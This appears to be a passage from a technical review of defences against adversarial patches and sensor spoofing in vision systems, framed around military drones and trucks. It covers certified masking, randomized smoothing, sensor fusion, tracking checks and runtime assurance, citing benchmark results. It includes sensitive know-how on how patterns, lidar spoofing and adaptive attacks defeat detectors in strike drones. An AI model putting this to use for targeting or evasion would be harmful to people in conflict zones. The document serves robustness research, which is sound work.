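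Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the most robust model correctly classified 78.8% of clean photographs and 62.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, which could change each pixel value by at most 4 brightness steps. The best ordinary model classified 91.0% of clean photographs correctly. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, but the adversarially trained models still averaged 8.5 percentage points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same design. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 steps, the most robust model classified 93.6% of images correctly when clean and 75.3% under attack. The models came from a public ranking that contains none newer than 2024.

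These figures are weak evidence about painted patterns. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 4 steps gives a perturbation of length 6.1. A patch covering 2% of the same image can have a length of about 55, so the training examples include nothing like it.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how far the protection carries over to other attacks. They trained networks against small changes to every pixel and tested them on six attacks that the training had not included, among them warping, optimised fog and optimised snow. In their scoring, 100 means that a network does as well as one trained against that very attack:

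| Limit per value during training | Accuracy on clean images | Score against the same type of attack | Average score against six other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 steps | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 steps | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 steps | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training tripled the average score against unfamiliar attacks, so some of the protection carries over. Stronger training lowered that score and greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

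Weather can also be a problem, since the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested did much worse in severe fog than a normally trained one. A drone with a detector trained this way might resist faint attacks better but find fewer trucks in fog.

### Training again when the attack changes

An opponent can switch to an attack that the engineers didn't train against. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) cite a benchmark with a wide range of attacks, on which the best defence kept only 3.3% accuracy against the attack it handled worst. They argue that designers should plan for quick updates, because no single model is likely to withstand every future attack.

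The obvious update is to train the existing model a little more on the new attack, but the model then tends to lose its resistance to the old ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, add a penalty to the training objective to limit this loss:

total loss = loss on attacked images + λ · average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂.

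Here h(x) is the list of raw scores that the network gives the possible labels, and x′ is an attacked version of x. The penalty grows with how far an attack can move these scores, whether or not the label changes. The researchers prove that the difference between a model's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the scores, apart from a small sampling term. If neither attack can move them far, a model that resists one should also do fairly well against the other.

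They tested the idea on three small image collections, with 100 passes through the data for the first training and 10 for each update. In a sequence of attacks that included faint pixel changes, slight warping and colour shifts, the penalty raised accuracy by 5.48 percentage points. An image counted as correct only if the model withstood every attack on it. Replacing the attacked images in the penalty with randomly noisy ones also helped during the first training, but the updates required real attacks.

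A five-point improvement is useful but modest, and the method assumes that the defender can generate the new attack. Ukrainian engineers facing striped trucks would have photographs of the paint but not the procedure used to design it. Photographs may be enough to defend against a pattern already painted on vehicles, since engineers can paste it onto other training images.

### Filters and added noise

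A vehicle can also process each image before it reaches the network. A bilateral filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, but gives little weight to neighbours of very different brightness. If an attack has raised and lowered the brightness of neighbouring pixels by 4 steps, the averaging cancels most of the change. Edges with strong contrast stay sharp, whether between a dark truck and pale sand or between black and white stripes. The filter therefore removes faint, fine patterns but leaves bold, coarse ones, which also survive distance and blur best.

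Added noise defeats an attack when it pushes the image back across the decision boundary. In the flat-boundary model, an attack that overshoots the boundary by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the camera's noise, survives in 98% of frames. If the software adds noise of 5σ, the total noise rises to 5.1σ and the attack survives in only 65%. But an attack that overshoots by 20σ still survives in more than 99.99% of frames. The added noise also causes errors on clean images. For images 4σ from the boundary, the error rate rises from 0.003% to about 22%. Engineers have to train the network on noisy images to recover some of that accuracy.

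Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) argue in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* that noise and bilateral filters complement each other. Noise defeats attacks that depend on thin regions of misclassified images, because a small random change moves the image out of such a region. It fails if the region is large and compact. An ideal filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, so it fails mainly when the misclassified region comes very close to the original.

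They first tested the combination on a small network and CIFAR-10 images, with changes of up to about 8 brightness steps:

| Processing | Clean images | Standard attack | Attack that averages over the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The two parts together gained more than the sum of their separate gains. Accuracy falls by about half when the attacker knows about the noise and includes it among the conditions to average over, as Athalye and colleagues did with viewing angles (last column).

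Stalder and colleagues then added the processing to a large, adversarially trained network. The combined network classified 90.1% of clean images correctly, 74.3% under AutoAttack and 73.0% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the noise. An earlier network of the same design, without the processing, had reached 93.0% on clean images and 71.4% under AutoAttack, but it was trained on three times as many artificial images, so the comparison isn't exact.

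They also wrote an attack against their own defence. It computes the perturbation on images that have gone through the filter but have no added noise. The defence still improved the accuracy of two smaller networks by at least 5.5 points in every test at the standard attack strength. At higher strengths, it looked much less effective against this attack than it had against others. The researchers suspect that the filter had partly hidden the gradient from those other attacks.

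The defence kept part of its benefit against attackers who knew about it, but all the attacks were faint. A truck crew that designs a pattern to survive printing, blur and camera grain has already prepared it for most of what this processing does.

### Randomized smoothing and its radius

Randomized smoothing also adds noise, but it provides a mathematical guarantee. The software makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and pB the probability that it gets the second most likely label.

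Suppose an attacker now shifts the original image by a distance r. Among all possible boundaries, a flat one lets the shift do the most damage. In that worst case, the leading label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r reaches

R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

No perturbation shorter than R can change the answer, however the attacker found it. The software can only estimate the probabilities by counting, so it uses a lower limit for pA and an upper limit for pB. The guarantee therefore holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

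With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.64 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A patch on 2% of a 224 by 224 colour image covers about 3,000 values. If each value changes by the full range, the perturbation has a length of about 55, or 86 times the radius. To stay within the radius, the patch could change each value by only about three brightness steps out of 255. Even changing a single pixel from black to white gives a length of 1.73, which exceeds the radius.

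More samples or more noise can't close this gap. If 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the radius at 99.9% confidence would be about 1.9. Reaching 55 with the same unanimous result would require noise with a standard deviation of more than 14 times the full brightness range, and no network could recognise anything in such a picture. Randomized smoothing provides no guarantee against a patch outside the radius, though such a patch may still fail.

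Camera grain barely affects this method. Grain of 10 brightness steps raises the total noise from 0.5 to 0.5015, and the network has already learned to work with noise of that size. However, the noise that the method adds hides small details. For example, a truck 20 pixels long and 8 wide might differ from the ground by 0.2 in brightness. Averaged over the truck's 160 pixels, the added noise shrinks to 0.04, so the truck remains visible. Averaged over a detail of 2 by 2 pixels, such as a turret hatch, the noise is 0.25, which is enough to hide the detail.

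### Masking a patch that could be anywhere

Other certified defences rely on the patch covering only part of the image. If the software hides that part, the patch has no effect, whatever its design. The patch's position is unknown, so the software has to try many positions.

PatchCleanser (2022), one of the best-known methods of this kind, applies masks in two rounds. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied it to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), with a square patch covering 2.4% of the image. They used a grid of 36 overlapping masks, sized so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever it is.

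The software first classifies 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels match, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy whose label differs from the majority label and classifies it again with each possible second mask added. If all the new labels for a copy match its original label, the software returns that label. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority label.

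The guarantee requires the network to read the unattacked sign correctly under all 666 pairs of masks, including pairs in which both masks are the same. If it does, the copy whose mask covers the patch has the correct label and keeps it under any second mask. A copy with a wrong label fails the test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. The defense therefore returns the correct label even if the attacker controls the labels of most copies.

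Saxena and colleagues obtained these results with ResNet-50 on 2,000 test images:

| Training | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, with defence | Certified against any such patch | Attacked images, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
| With pairs of masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

Ordinary training failed because a mask over the centre of a sign can hide the digits. With a smaller network, central masks raised the error rate above 50%, and none of the 651 speed-limit images received a certificate. Training on masked images taught the networks to use whatever remained visible.

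The guarantee covers stable and fragile patches equally, because it holds for any content inside the patch. It doesn't cover a second patch or a larger one. If a 6-metre truck fills the width of a square crop, a square patch covering 2.4% of the crop's area is about 93 centimetres wide at the truck's scale. Stripes over the whole truck far exceed this limit.

The certificate requires the network to recognise the object in the camera's actual image, even with two parts hidden. Noise such as fog or mud removes further information, so the certified share would probably fall in bad weather. Saxena and colleagues added all their patches digitally and didn't report results by weather. Failures may also cluster, because a certificate that fails when a mask hides the only distinctive part of a vehicle will probably fail in most frames of the approach.

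A simpler version, certified detection, only raises a warning. *MRCert* (2026) explains that it compares the label of the unmasked image with the labels of copies that each have one mask, and reports any disagreement. This takes only one round but doesn't provide a correct label. The network must also tolerate masks, or ordinary images would cause constant warnings.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round by overlapping the masks more, so that a chosen number of them, k, cover each possible patch position. If the masked copies receive different labels and one label occurs exactly k times, the software returns that label. The paper reports certified accuracy on ordinary photographs up to 13.4 percentage points above PatchCleanser's.

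### Small windows and redesigned signs

Some certified defences limit the receptive field, which is the area of the image that each part of the network can use. Suppose a network classifies a 224 by 224 pixel image through windows of 33 by 33 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart, and each of the 576 windows casts one vote for a label. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, can touch at most 64 windows. The attacker can therefore move at most 64 votes from the correct label to another, so the patch cannot change the result if the correct label leads by more than 128 votes.

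However, each window contains only about 2% of the picture, and many objects are hard to recognise from so little. Lyu and colleagues note small receptive fields can lower accuracy on clean images. In *RED*, Yang (2024) tested a related method that classifies many small visible parts of a sign and takes a majority vote. Accuracy on clean American signs fell from 99% to 82%. When a patch covered 10% of the sign, the method's accuracy was 75%, compared with 5% for an undefended network. On German signs, accuracy was higher with such a patch (91%) than without one (84%), so a stronger attack against this defence must exist.

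Yang's own solution is to give each type of sign a background of coloured squares, chosen so that even a small part of the background identifies the type. Accuracy on clean signs returned to 99%. He also printed several of the signs and photographed each about 50 times in different places, lighting and weather. Accuracy on these photographs was between 93% and 99% under various patch attacks.

An army could use this approach for objects it controls, such as landing pads, route markers or its own vehicles. It can't choose the background of an enemy truck, and a pattern that helps its own drones recognise a vehicle might also help the enemy's drones.

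### Guarantees for detectors

A detector produces many boxes, so its guarantees are usually weaker than a classifier's. DetectorGuard (2021) guarantees that a patch can't hide certain objects without causing an alert. ObjectSeeker (2023) guarantees that some box will still overlap the object sufficiently. It draws lines across the image, hides everything on one side of each line, and runs the detector on the rest. At least one of these partial images excludes the patch, and the object may still be recognisable there. Neither method rules out false boxes or guarantees the true box's exact position, and a shifted box can be enough to send a drone towards an empty stretch of road.

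In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared both with defences that offer no guarantee. The task was to find pedestrians who carried one patch designed to hide them. The table gives average precision on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Defence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 43.7 |
| DetectorGuard (certified) | 68.5 | 70.6 |
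| ObjectSeeker (certified) | 69.2 | 71.5 |
| NutNet (not certified) | 87.4 | 86.1 |

These results come from tests against one known attack and are not guaranteed minimums, so they favour the uncertified defence. ObjectSeeker also has to be set up for an expected number of patches, and its computing time grows exponentially with that number.

### Finding patches and unfamiliar inputs

Most defences without a guarantee try to find the patch and remove it. Some use a second network trained to recognise patches. Others search for features typical of patches, such as abrupt changes in brightness. NutNet uses a model of ordinary images to locate regions that don't fit.

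Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences on 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. Without a defence, average precision across all detectors was 30.7. The defences raised it to between 56.2 and 76.5, and NutNet scored highest. Patches that resembled natural pictures, such as a dog, were much harder to remove, but they were weaker attacks and left precision above 70 without a defence.

Unfamiliar patterns caused bigger problems. The researchers retrained three defences on their new collection and then tested them on two clothing patterns that the collection's training part didn't include:

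| Defence | Cloak pattern, before and after | T-shirt pattern, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adyolo | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

A varied collection of patches evidently helps with new ones, though Adyolo's scores stayed far below the others' even after retraining. A military user would need a similar collection for trucks viewed from above.

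The researchers also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone at distances up to 9 metres, in five levels of light and from many angles. The defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera directly, where precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and helped the defences. PAD, one of the best defences in the digital tests, sometimes removed people because it mistook them for patches. The test used only 540 pictures, so the results for single conditions are rough, but the defences seem unreliable in dim light.

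Out-of-distribution detection is a broader test that measures how far an image, or the network's internal response to it, lies from the training data, and raises an alarm when that distance exceeds a threshold. It might flag a striped truck, but it might also flag snow, so an alarm doesn't show whether the vehicle is under attack. If 1% of ordinary frames exceed the threshold, a camera running at 30 frames per second produces 18 false alarms a minute.

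A test of the whole image can also miss a small patch. At 50 metres, a 1-metre patch covers about 120 of the 410,000 pixels in the wide-angle frame used earlier. Testing each region separately makes the patch easier to detect, but it also makes false alarms from mud, netting and broken windows more likely.

Another test adds noise and checks whether the label changes. It would catch many of the attacked images that Bell and colleagues studied, because their labels changed under much less noise than the labels of clean images did. The test misses stable attacks, which matter most on a moving vehicle, because their labels don't change under noise.

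### When the attacker knows the defence

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester attacks the whole system, including the defence. If g is the filter, f the network and A the score of a patch detector, the attack becomes

minimise over δ:  L(f(g(x + δ)), y*) + c · A(x + δ),

where y* is the label the attacker wants and c sets how much effort goes into avoiding the alarm. Against a random defence, the tester averages this expression over the random choices.

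Many defences have looked strong only because an ordinary attack couldn't calculate a useful gradient through them. If a filter rounds every pixel to the nearest of eight brightness levels, a tiny change usually leaves the filter's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack stops. The weakness remains, and a tester can find it by keeping the rounding when computing the network's output but replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

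Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks substantially weakened many of the patch defences. LGS detects abrupt changes in brightness, so an attacker can get past it with a smoother patch. SAC was also easy to bypass. PAD resisted the attacks well, which the researchers attribute to its large and complex segmentation model, which makes gradient-based optimisation difficult. This may protect it only until somebody finds a better optimisation method. Two other defences, Jedi and Zmask, detect properties that make patches effective, so an attacker who avoids detection also weakens the patch. This is a better reason to expect lasting resistance, although both scored below 60 in the main comparison.

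Certified accuracy helps here because it doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Saxena and colleagues designed their patches against the undefended network, so 85.7% probably overstates accuracy against an attacker who knows about the masks. The certificate guarantees at least 60.0% accuracy on the same test images against any patch of the permitted size.

An opponent who has recovered an unencrypted drone can design an attack to defeat its defence, known as an adaptive attack, because the defence is on the same module as the network. An opponent who has only watched drones miss trucks can't do this directly, so even a defence that fails adaptive tests may help against them.

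### What an onboard computer can run

A drone processing 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each frame. Adversarial training fits easily within that limit because all the extra computation happens beforehand. Stalder and colleagues report that it takes about nine times the computation of ordinary training. Their filter and noise also add little computation at run time.

Defences that run the network many times are harder to fit. Suppose one run on a small crop takes 5 milliseconds, the runs follow one another, and the drone flies at 20 metres a second:

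| Method | Runs | Time | Distance flown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 1 | 0.005 s | 0.1 m |
| Double masking, if all first-round labels agree | 36 | 0.18 s | 3.6 m |
| Randomized smoothing with 100 copies | 100 | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| CertMask with four times 36 masks | 144 | 0.72 s | 14 m |
| Double masking with all combinations | 666 | 3.3 s | 67 m |

Processing several copies at once on a graphics processor would shorten these times, but the detector and the tracker need the same processor. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, longer than the 25 seconds a strike drone takes to fly its last 500 metres.

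A practical design might use an adversarially trained detector on every frame, a fast patch remover if its false alarms are tolerable, and masking only on the crop around a chosen target. A drone circling at 200 metres can spend three seconds on the masking check before it reports a truck. A strike drone has less choice about when to run the check, because too early the patch is still too small in the image to matter. In the earlier example with a wide-angle camera, the patch starts to work about 55 metres from the truck. The drone covers that distance in 2.75 seconds, which is less time than the full set of masks requires.

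## Vehicles that stay dependable when a sensor or model is fooled

Even a well-defended detector misses some adversarial patterns, and a strike drone may not have time for the most thorough image checks. Engineers therefore also design the rest of the vehicle to cope with wrong detections. They can add a different kind of sensor, compare detections with other information, keep a simpler controller in reserve, or pass the decision to a person.

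### Early and late fusion

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches the results. *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan's 2026 review of attacks on road vehicles, gives a typical matching rule. The software projects the lidar's bounding box into the camera image and treats it and the camera's box as one object if their overlap exceeds a threshold. The overlap is the area the boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For two equal boxes offset sideways by a fraction f of their width, it is (1 − f)/(1 + f). With a threshold of 0.5, an attack that shifts the camera's box by just over a third of its width breaks the match, although both sensors still detect the object.

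Early fusion merges sensor data before detection. The software calculates which camera pixel each lidar point falls on, attaches the image information from that pixel to the point, and passes the combined data to a single network. This network can use evidence too faint for detection with either sensor alone, but false data from one sensor can affect all its results. Training determines how much the network relies on each sensor.

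Both methods need data from the same moment. A camera frame and a lidar scan may be a tenth of a second apart, and a truck at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in that time. Bagchi and colleagues list fusion with badly timed, missing or deliberately false data among the open problems for military robots.

### How much a second sensor helps

Suppose an attack fools the camera with probability 0.1 and the lidar with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail with probability 0.01. But perhaps a fifth of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects both, such as thick dust, or a tarpaulin that changes the truck's colour and shape. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.02, and each sensor fails for its own reasons with probability 0.08, so

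P(both fail) ≈ 0.02 + 0.08² ≈ 0.026.

The second sensor still removes about three quarters of the failures, but the remaining risk is 2.6 times what it would be if the sensors failed independently. A third sensor of the same quality would lower the risk from 0.01 to 0.001 if all failures were independent. With the shared cause, it lowers the risk only from 0.026 to about 0.0205, and adding more sensors cannot bring it below 0.02. A sensor with different weaknesses is therefore more useful than another accurate one with the same weaknesses.

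The benefit also depends on the rule for combining detections. In the next table, each sensor is assumed to miss a real object 10% of the time and report a false one 5% of the time.

| Rule for reporting an object | Misses, independent | Misses, a fifth shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, a fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors detects it | 1% | 2.6% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
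| Both sensors detect it | 19% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.2% |
| At least two of three detect it | 2.8% | 3.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

If a vehicle has two sensors, an attacker who can fool only one of them can create a phantom truck when the vehicle accepts a detection from either sensor, or hide a real truck when it requires both to agree. Requiring a majority of three sensors forces the attacker to fool two for either attack. A supply robot that has to avoid people might still accept a detection from either of two sensors, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a collision, but a drone that attacks what it detects needs a stricter rule.

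### The Uber crash without an attacker

In their 2022 RAND report, Zhang and colleagues recommend sensor fusion because a printed pattern that fools a camera would not fool a radar. They also use the fatal Uber crash of 2018 to explain why a simple vote may not be enough. The car's camera didn't detect a woman with a bicycle until two seconds before the impact, although investigators considered the road adequately lit. Two of the car's three systems (lidar, radar and camera) failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would have rejected the one correct result.

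The car's software probably did not use voting or any other form of sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues infer from the investigators' timeline that it relied on individual sensors as their detections appeared. The crash is therefore weak evidence against well-designed fusion. It is better evidence that different sensors can fail for the same reason, since a situation that was unusual for one sensor system was also unusual for another.

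Zhang and colleagues recommend that the software keep a running model of the objects around the vehicle and match each new detection to it, whatever the detection's current label. They compare this to a multi-hypothesis tracker, which keeps several explanations open at once. If the camera reports a bicycle and the lidar reports an unknown object a metre away, the tracker can keep both "one object" and "two objects" as possibilities until later detections make one more likely.

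### Attacks on fused systems

Adversarial attacks can now target cameras and lidar together, at least in digital tests, although Zhang and colleagues also wrote that attacks were limited to one type of sensor. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted a computer model of a traffic cone into recorded drives. They changed its colours, shifted parts of its surface by up to 10 centimetres, and calculated how it would appear to the front camera and in every lidar sweep the detector used, including past ones. They counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. The attack succeeded in 80.7% of cases against the fused detector BEVFusion and in every case against another, DeepInteraction.

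They also gave each sensor the altered cone separately and measured the detectors' average confidence:

| Sensor data with the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

DeepInteraction almost completely failed to detect the cone when only the camera data changed, so its lidar provided little protection. Changing only the cone's colours succeeded in 23% of cases against BEVFusion, which relied more on lidar, and the attacker had to change the cone's shape as well to reach 80.7%. A second sensor can therefore make an attack harder, but how much harder depends on the network, even when the sensors are the same.

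A version of the cone trained for several angles also worked consistently against DeepInteraction, whose average confidence stayed at about 0.05 or less at distances from 5 to 10 metres and when the cone was turned by up to 45 degrees. However, Cui and colleagues had full knowledge of the networks, tested only one type of object and built no physical cone. Detection confidence was not very high even for the unaltered cone, so an object detected with a confidence of 0.9 might be harder to hide.

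Attacks on lidar alone can also defeat a detector that combines lidar with camera images. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulated lidar spoofing in recorded drives and tested nine detectors, one of which, LoGoNet, also uses camera images. When the attack removed all lidar points from a 20-degree sector around a vehicle, LoGoNet missed the vehicle in almost every attacked frame, although the attack didn't change the camera data. The test counts a detection only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%, so some of these misses may be slightly misplaced boxes.

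Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried to make camera and lidar data both show an object that wasn't there. They pasted a car or pedestrian into 400 road images and added matching points to the lidar data, and the detector reported the phantom in 342 scenes (85.5%). This is weak evidence about real attacks because they edited the sensor data directly and assumed that an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer could produce the same data. On a road, the attacker would have to hit the same spot with both devices within about a tenth of a second while the vehicle moved, and bright sunlight would weaken the projection. Their detector, PointPillars, was also originally designed for lidar alone, so it is unclear how much the pasted images contributed.

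Radar may be harder to disturb than cameras. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacked five systems that combine the two. Moderate changes to the camera images severely degraded the systems' performance, while changes to the radar data had smaller effects. Zhou suggests estimating each sensor's reliability during operation and relying less on a doubtful one. This should help against dirt or glare, which often produce visibly poor data, but less against a painted pattern, which a camera can record perfectly.

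Only a few of the 48 studies in the 2026 review deal with sensor fusion, and the review excludes drones because their sensors differ from those of cars. A cheap strike drone with one camera has no second sensor to combine with the camera.

### Tracking over several frames

A detector can also combine successive frames from the same sensor. In one test by Zhang, Panse and colleagues, a detector that used four lidar frames missed the target about 47% of the time when the attack affected only the newest frame. The rate rose to about 90% once the attack had affected all four, which takes 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. When the newest frame was clean again, the rate fell to about 15%, although the other three still contained false data, so the detector evidently gave most weight to the newest frame.

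Using earlier lidar frames helped detectors resist attacks that hide a vehicle, but not attacks that create a phantom one. In the test with the widest sector, the attack hid a vehicle from a 32-frame detector 50% of the time and from a single-frame detector 77% of the time. In the hardest phantom test, the 32-frame detector reported the false vehicle in 50% of cases and the single-frame detector in 32%. The researchers suspect that the weakness to phantoms comes from the training data, because engineers often copy objects from one lidar scene into another to create more examples, much as an attacker inserts false points. They also tested a memory module that compares each new scan with the network's prediction. It reduced the success of attacks that remove points, from 87% to 82% with the widest sector, but made phantom attacks slightly more successful in most tests.

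### Checks against physics, maps and motion

A vehicle can compare a detection with information that the attacked image can't change, such as the object's behaviour over time. *That Person Moves Like a Car* (2023), which the 2025 review *SoK* cites, uses consistency in space and time to detect attacks that change an object's label. For example, a "pedestrian" moving along a road at 50 km/h is suspicious.

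A tracker can reject movement that would require an implausible acceleration. In the earlier example, an attack shifted a parked truck's box by 18 metres in one second. The truck would have to accelerate at 36 m/s², nearly four times the acceleration of gravity, to move that far, so a tracker that allows at most 3 m/s² would reject the shift. If the attack spread the same shift over ten seconds, the apparent acceleration would be only 0.36 m/s² and the tracker would accept it.

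Maps can help a vehicle reject implausible detections, such as a truck in the middle of a lake. They work less well at the front, where, as Bagchi and colleagues note, collapsed buildings and new barriers can quickly make existing knowledge of a city obsolete. A map check that is too strict would also reject real vehicles driving across a field.

Inertial sensors measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation without outside signals, so they can reveal a spoofed satellite position that suddenly jumps by two kilometres. But their errors grow with time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can stay within that uncertainty.

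A drone can use a camera and inertial sensors together to test whether an object has height. If the drone flies 20 metres sideways at a height of 100 metres, the top of a 3-metre-high truck appears to shift by about 60 centimetres relative to the ground, or about three pixels for the wide-angle camera pointing straight down. An outline painted on the ground doesn't shift, so the drone could recognise it as a decoy. At 200 metres the truck's shift is less than one pixel, too little for a reliable test.

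A stable attack on a real truck can pass all these checks. If a pattern makes the detector label the truck as a bus, the object still moves along a road at a plausible speed, has height and keeps the same label from frame to frame. If the pattern hides the truck, there is no box to check, and the drone can notice the problem only if it has another sensor that detects the truck or if it detected the truck earlier. A truck that vanishes on open ground when the drone comes within 55 metres is suspicious, and the drone could continue towards the truck's predicted position. Consistency checks are therefore more useful against phantoms, sudden jumps and unstable attacks than against a pattern that hides a vehicle from the start.

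### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance limits what a wrong detection can make the vehicle do. In the Simplex architecture, its best-known form, a capable but unproven controller normally drives the vehicle, a simple safe controller is the backup, and a monitor switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) emphasises that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system.

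The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still prevent an accident. For a drone approaching a wall, one possible rule is to switch when

d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + e,

where d is the measured distance to the wall, v the speed, t the delay before braking begins, a the deceleration and e an allowance for measurement error. At 20 metres a second, with t = 0.2 seconds, a = 5 m/s² and e = 5 metres, the monitor has to take over at 49 metres.

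This works only if d is roughly right. If a pattern hides the wall from the camera and the monitor uses the same camera, the monitor never switches. A separate laser rangefinder would remove this weakness, because it measures distance without recognising anything. An attacker could still use a false echo to make the drone brake whenever they want, which may be all they need in combat.

A drone that overlooks its target and flies home has met every safety condition but failed its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a check on whether the vehicle, after carrying out a command, could still reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. If a drone has battery power for 20 kilometres and its base is 8 kilometres away, such a monitor would reject a 7-kilometre detour away from base to chase a possible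 phantom, because the drone would have 13 kilometres of range left for a 15-kilometre return. The monitor would not reveal a truck that the detector had missed.

### Control with a guarantee

Engineers can design one controller that tolerates a known amount of error in its inputs, instead of switching between controllers. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* for a car that judges road grip by camera. A network classifies the weather or road surface, and software converts the label into a range of values for how strongly the tyres resist sliding sideways. The controller then chooses the highest speed at which the car stays stable across the whole range.

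The guarantee comes from randomized smoothing but covers only dangerous errors, such as mistaking snow for sunshine, which could make the car skid. Mistaking sunshine for snow only slows it down. The certified radius follows from the same formula as before, except that the most likely unsafe label replaces the runner-up. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the model labels noisy copies of a picture "light rain" 60% of the time, "heavy rain" 35% and "sunny" 5%. The ordinary radius is 0.16. Because "heavy rain" is a safe mistake, the radius for safe control is 0.47, about three times as large.

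Yang and colleagues measured how unstable the car became under attack, where 0 means it stayed close to the centre of its lane. The best version of their method reduced instability from 200 to 6.36 on images from the Carla driving simulator, and from 61.5 to 6.82 and 37.5 to 18.99 on two collections of real road images. These values are above zero, so the guarantee didn't hold for every attacked image. A second version, which predicts the range of tyre grip directly, reduced instability from 200 to 0 on all three collections.

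The second version works by being cautious. If engineers assume a stronger attack, the predicted range widens and the car drives more slowly, eventually stopping. The certified radii, between about 0.6 and 2.3, are much too small to cover a painted patch. The guarantee also covers only the car's stability on its road surface, so a stable car could still hit a vehicle that its detector had missed.

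### How much noise a controller tolerates

Some neural controllers receive a few measurements, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, instead of an image. Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, calculate the smallest measurement error that can lead such a controller into an accident.

The method builds a tree of possible futures from a given starting state. Each branch is an action the controller might take, such as a left turn, and a verification program calculates the smallest error that would make the network choose it. The method measures each path by the largest error it needs at any step, and always extends the path with the lowest value. The first path to reach an accident therefore needs the least error of any that do, and any smaller error is harmless from that starting state within the number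 of steps examined.

| System | Smallest error that led to a failure, as a share of the measurement range |
|---|---|
| Neural version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones | 0.6% |
| Aircraft rejoining a formation | 7.2% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 1.6% |
| Simulated moon lander | 0.1% |

For the ACAS Xu network, 0.6% corresponds to about 117 metres in distance and 2.3 degrees in angle. In the formation test, position errors reached 22 metres. These are the lowest figures Krish and colleagues found among the starting states they tried, so an untested state could be worse.

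Persistent errors mattered more than a single large error. An error at only one step did not cause a failure in any of the four systems, and most accidents with the two aircraft systems required errors in more than 75% of steps. Random noise rarely pushes a controller the same way for that long, but a stable attack on the sensor that supplies the measurements could.

The calculation can also show when a test overestimates how much error a network can tolerate. For the pole on a cart, the proven limit was 1.6%, but two established attack methods succeeded only with errors above 10%, so a tester who used only those two would have overestimated the tolerance at least sixfold. A third method, which trains a second network to mislead the one being tested, succeeded at 1.65%.

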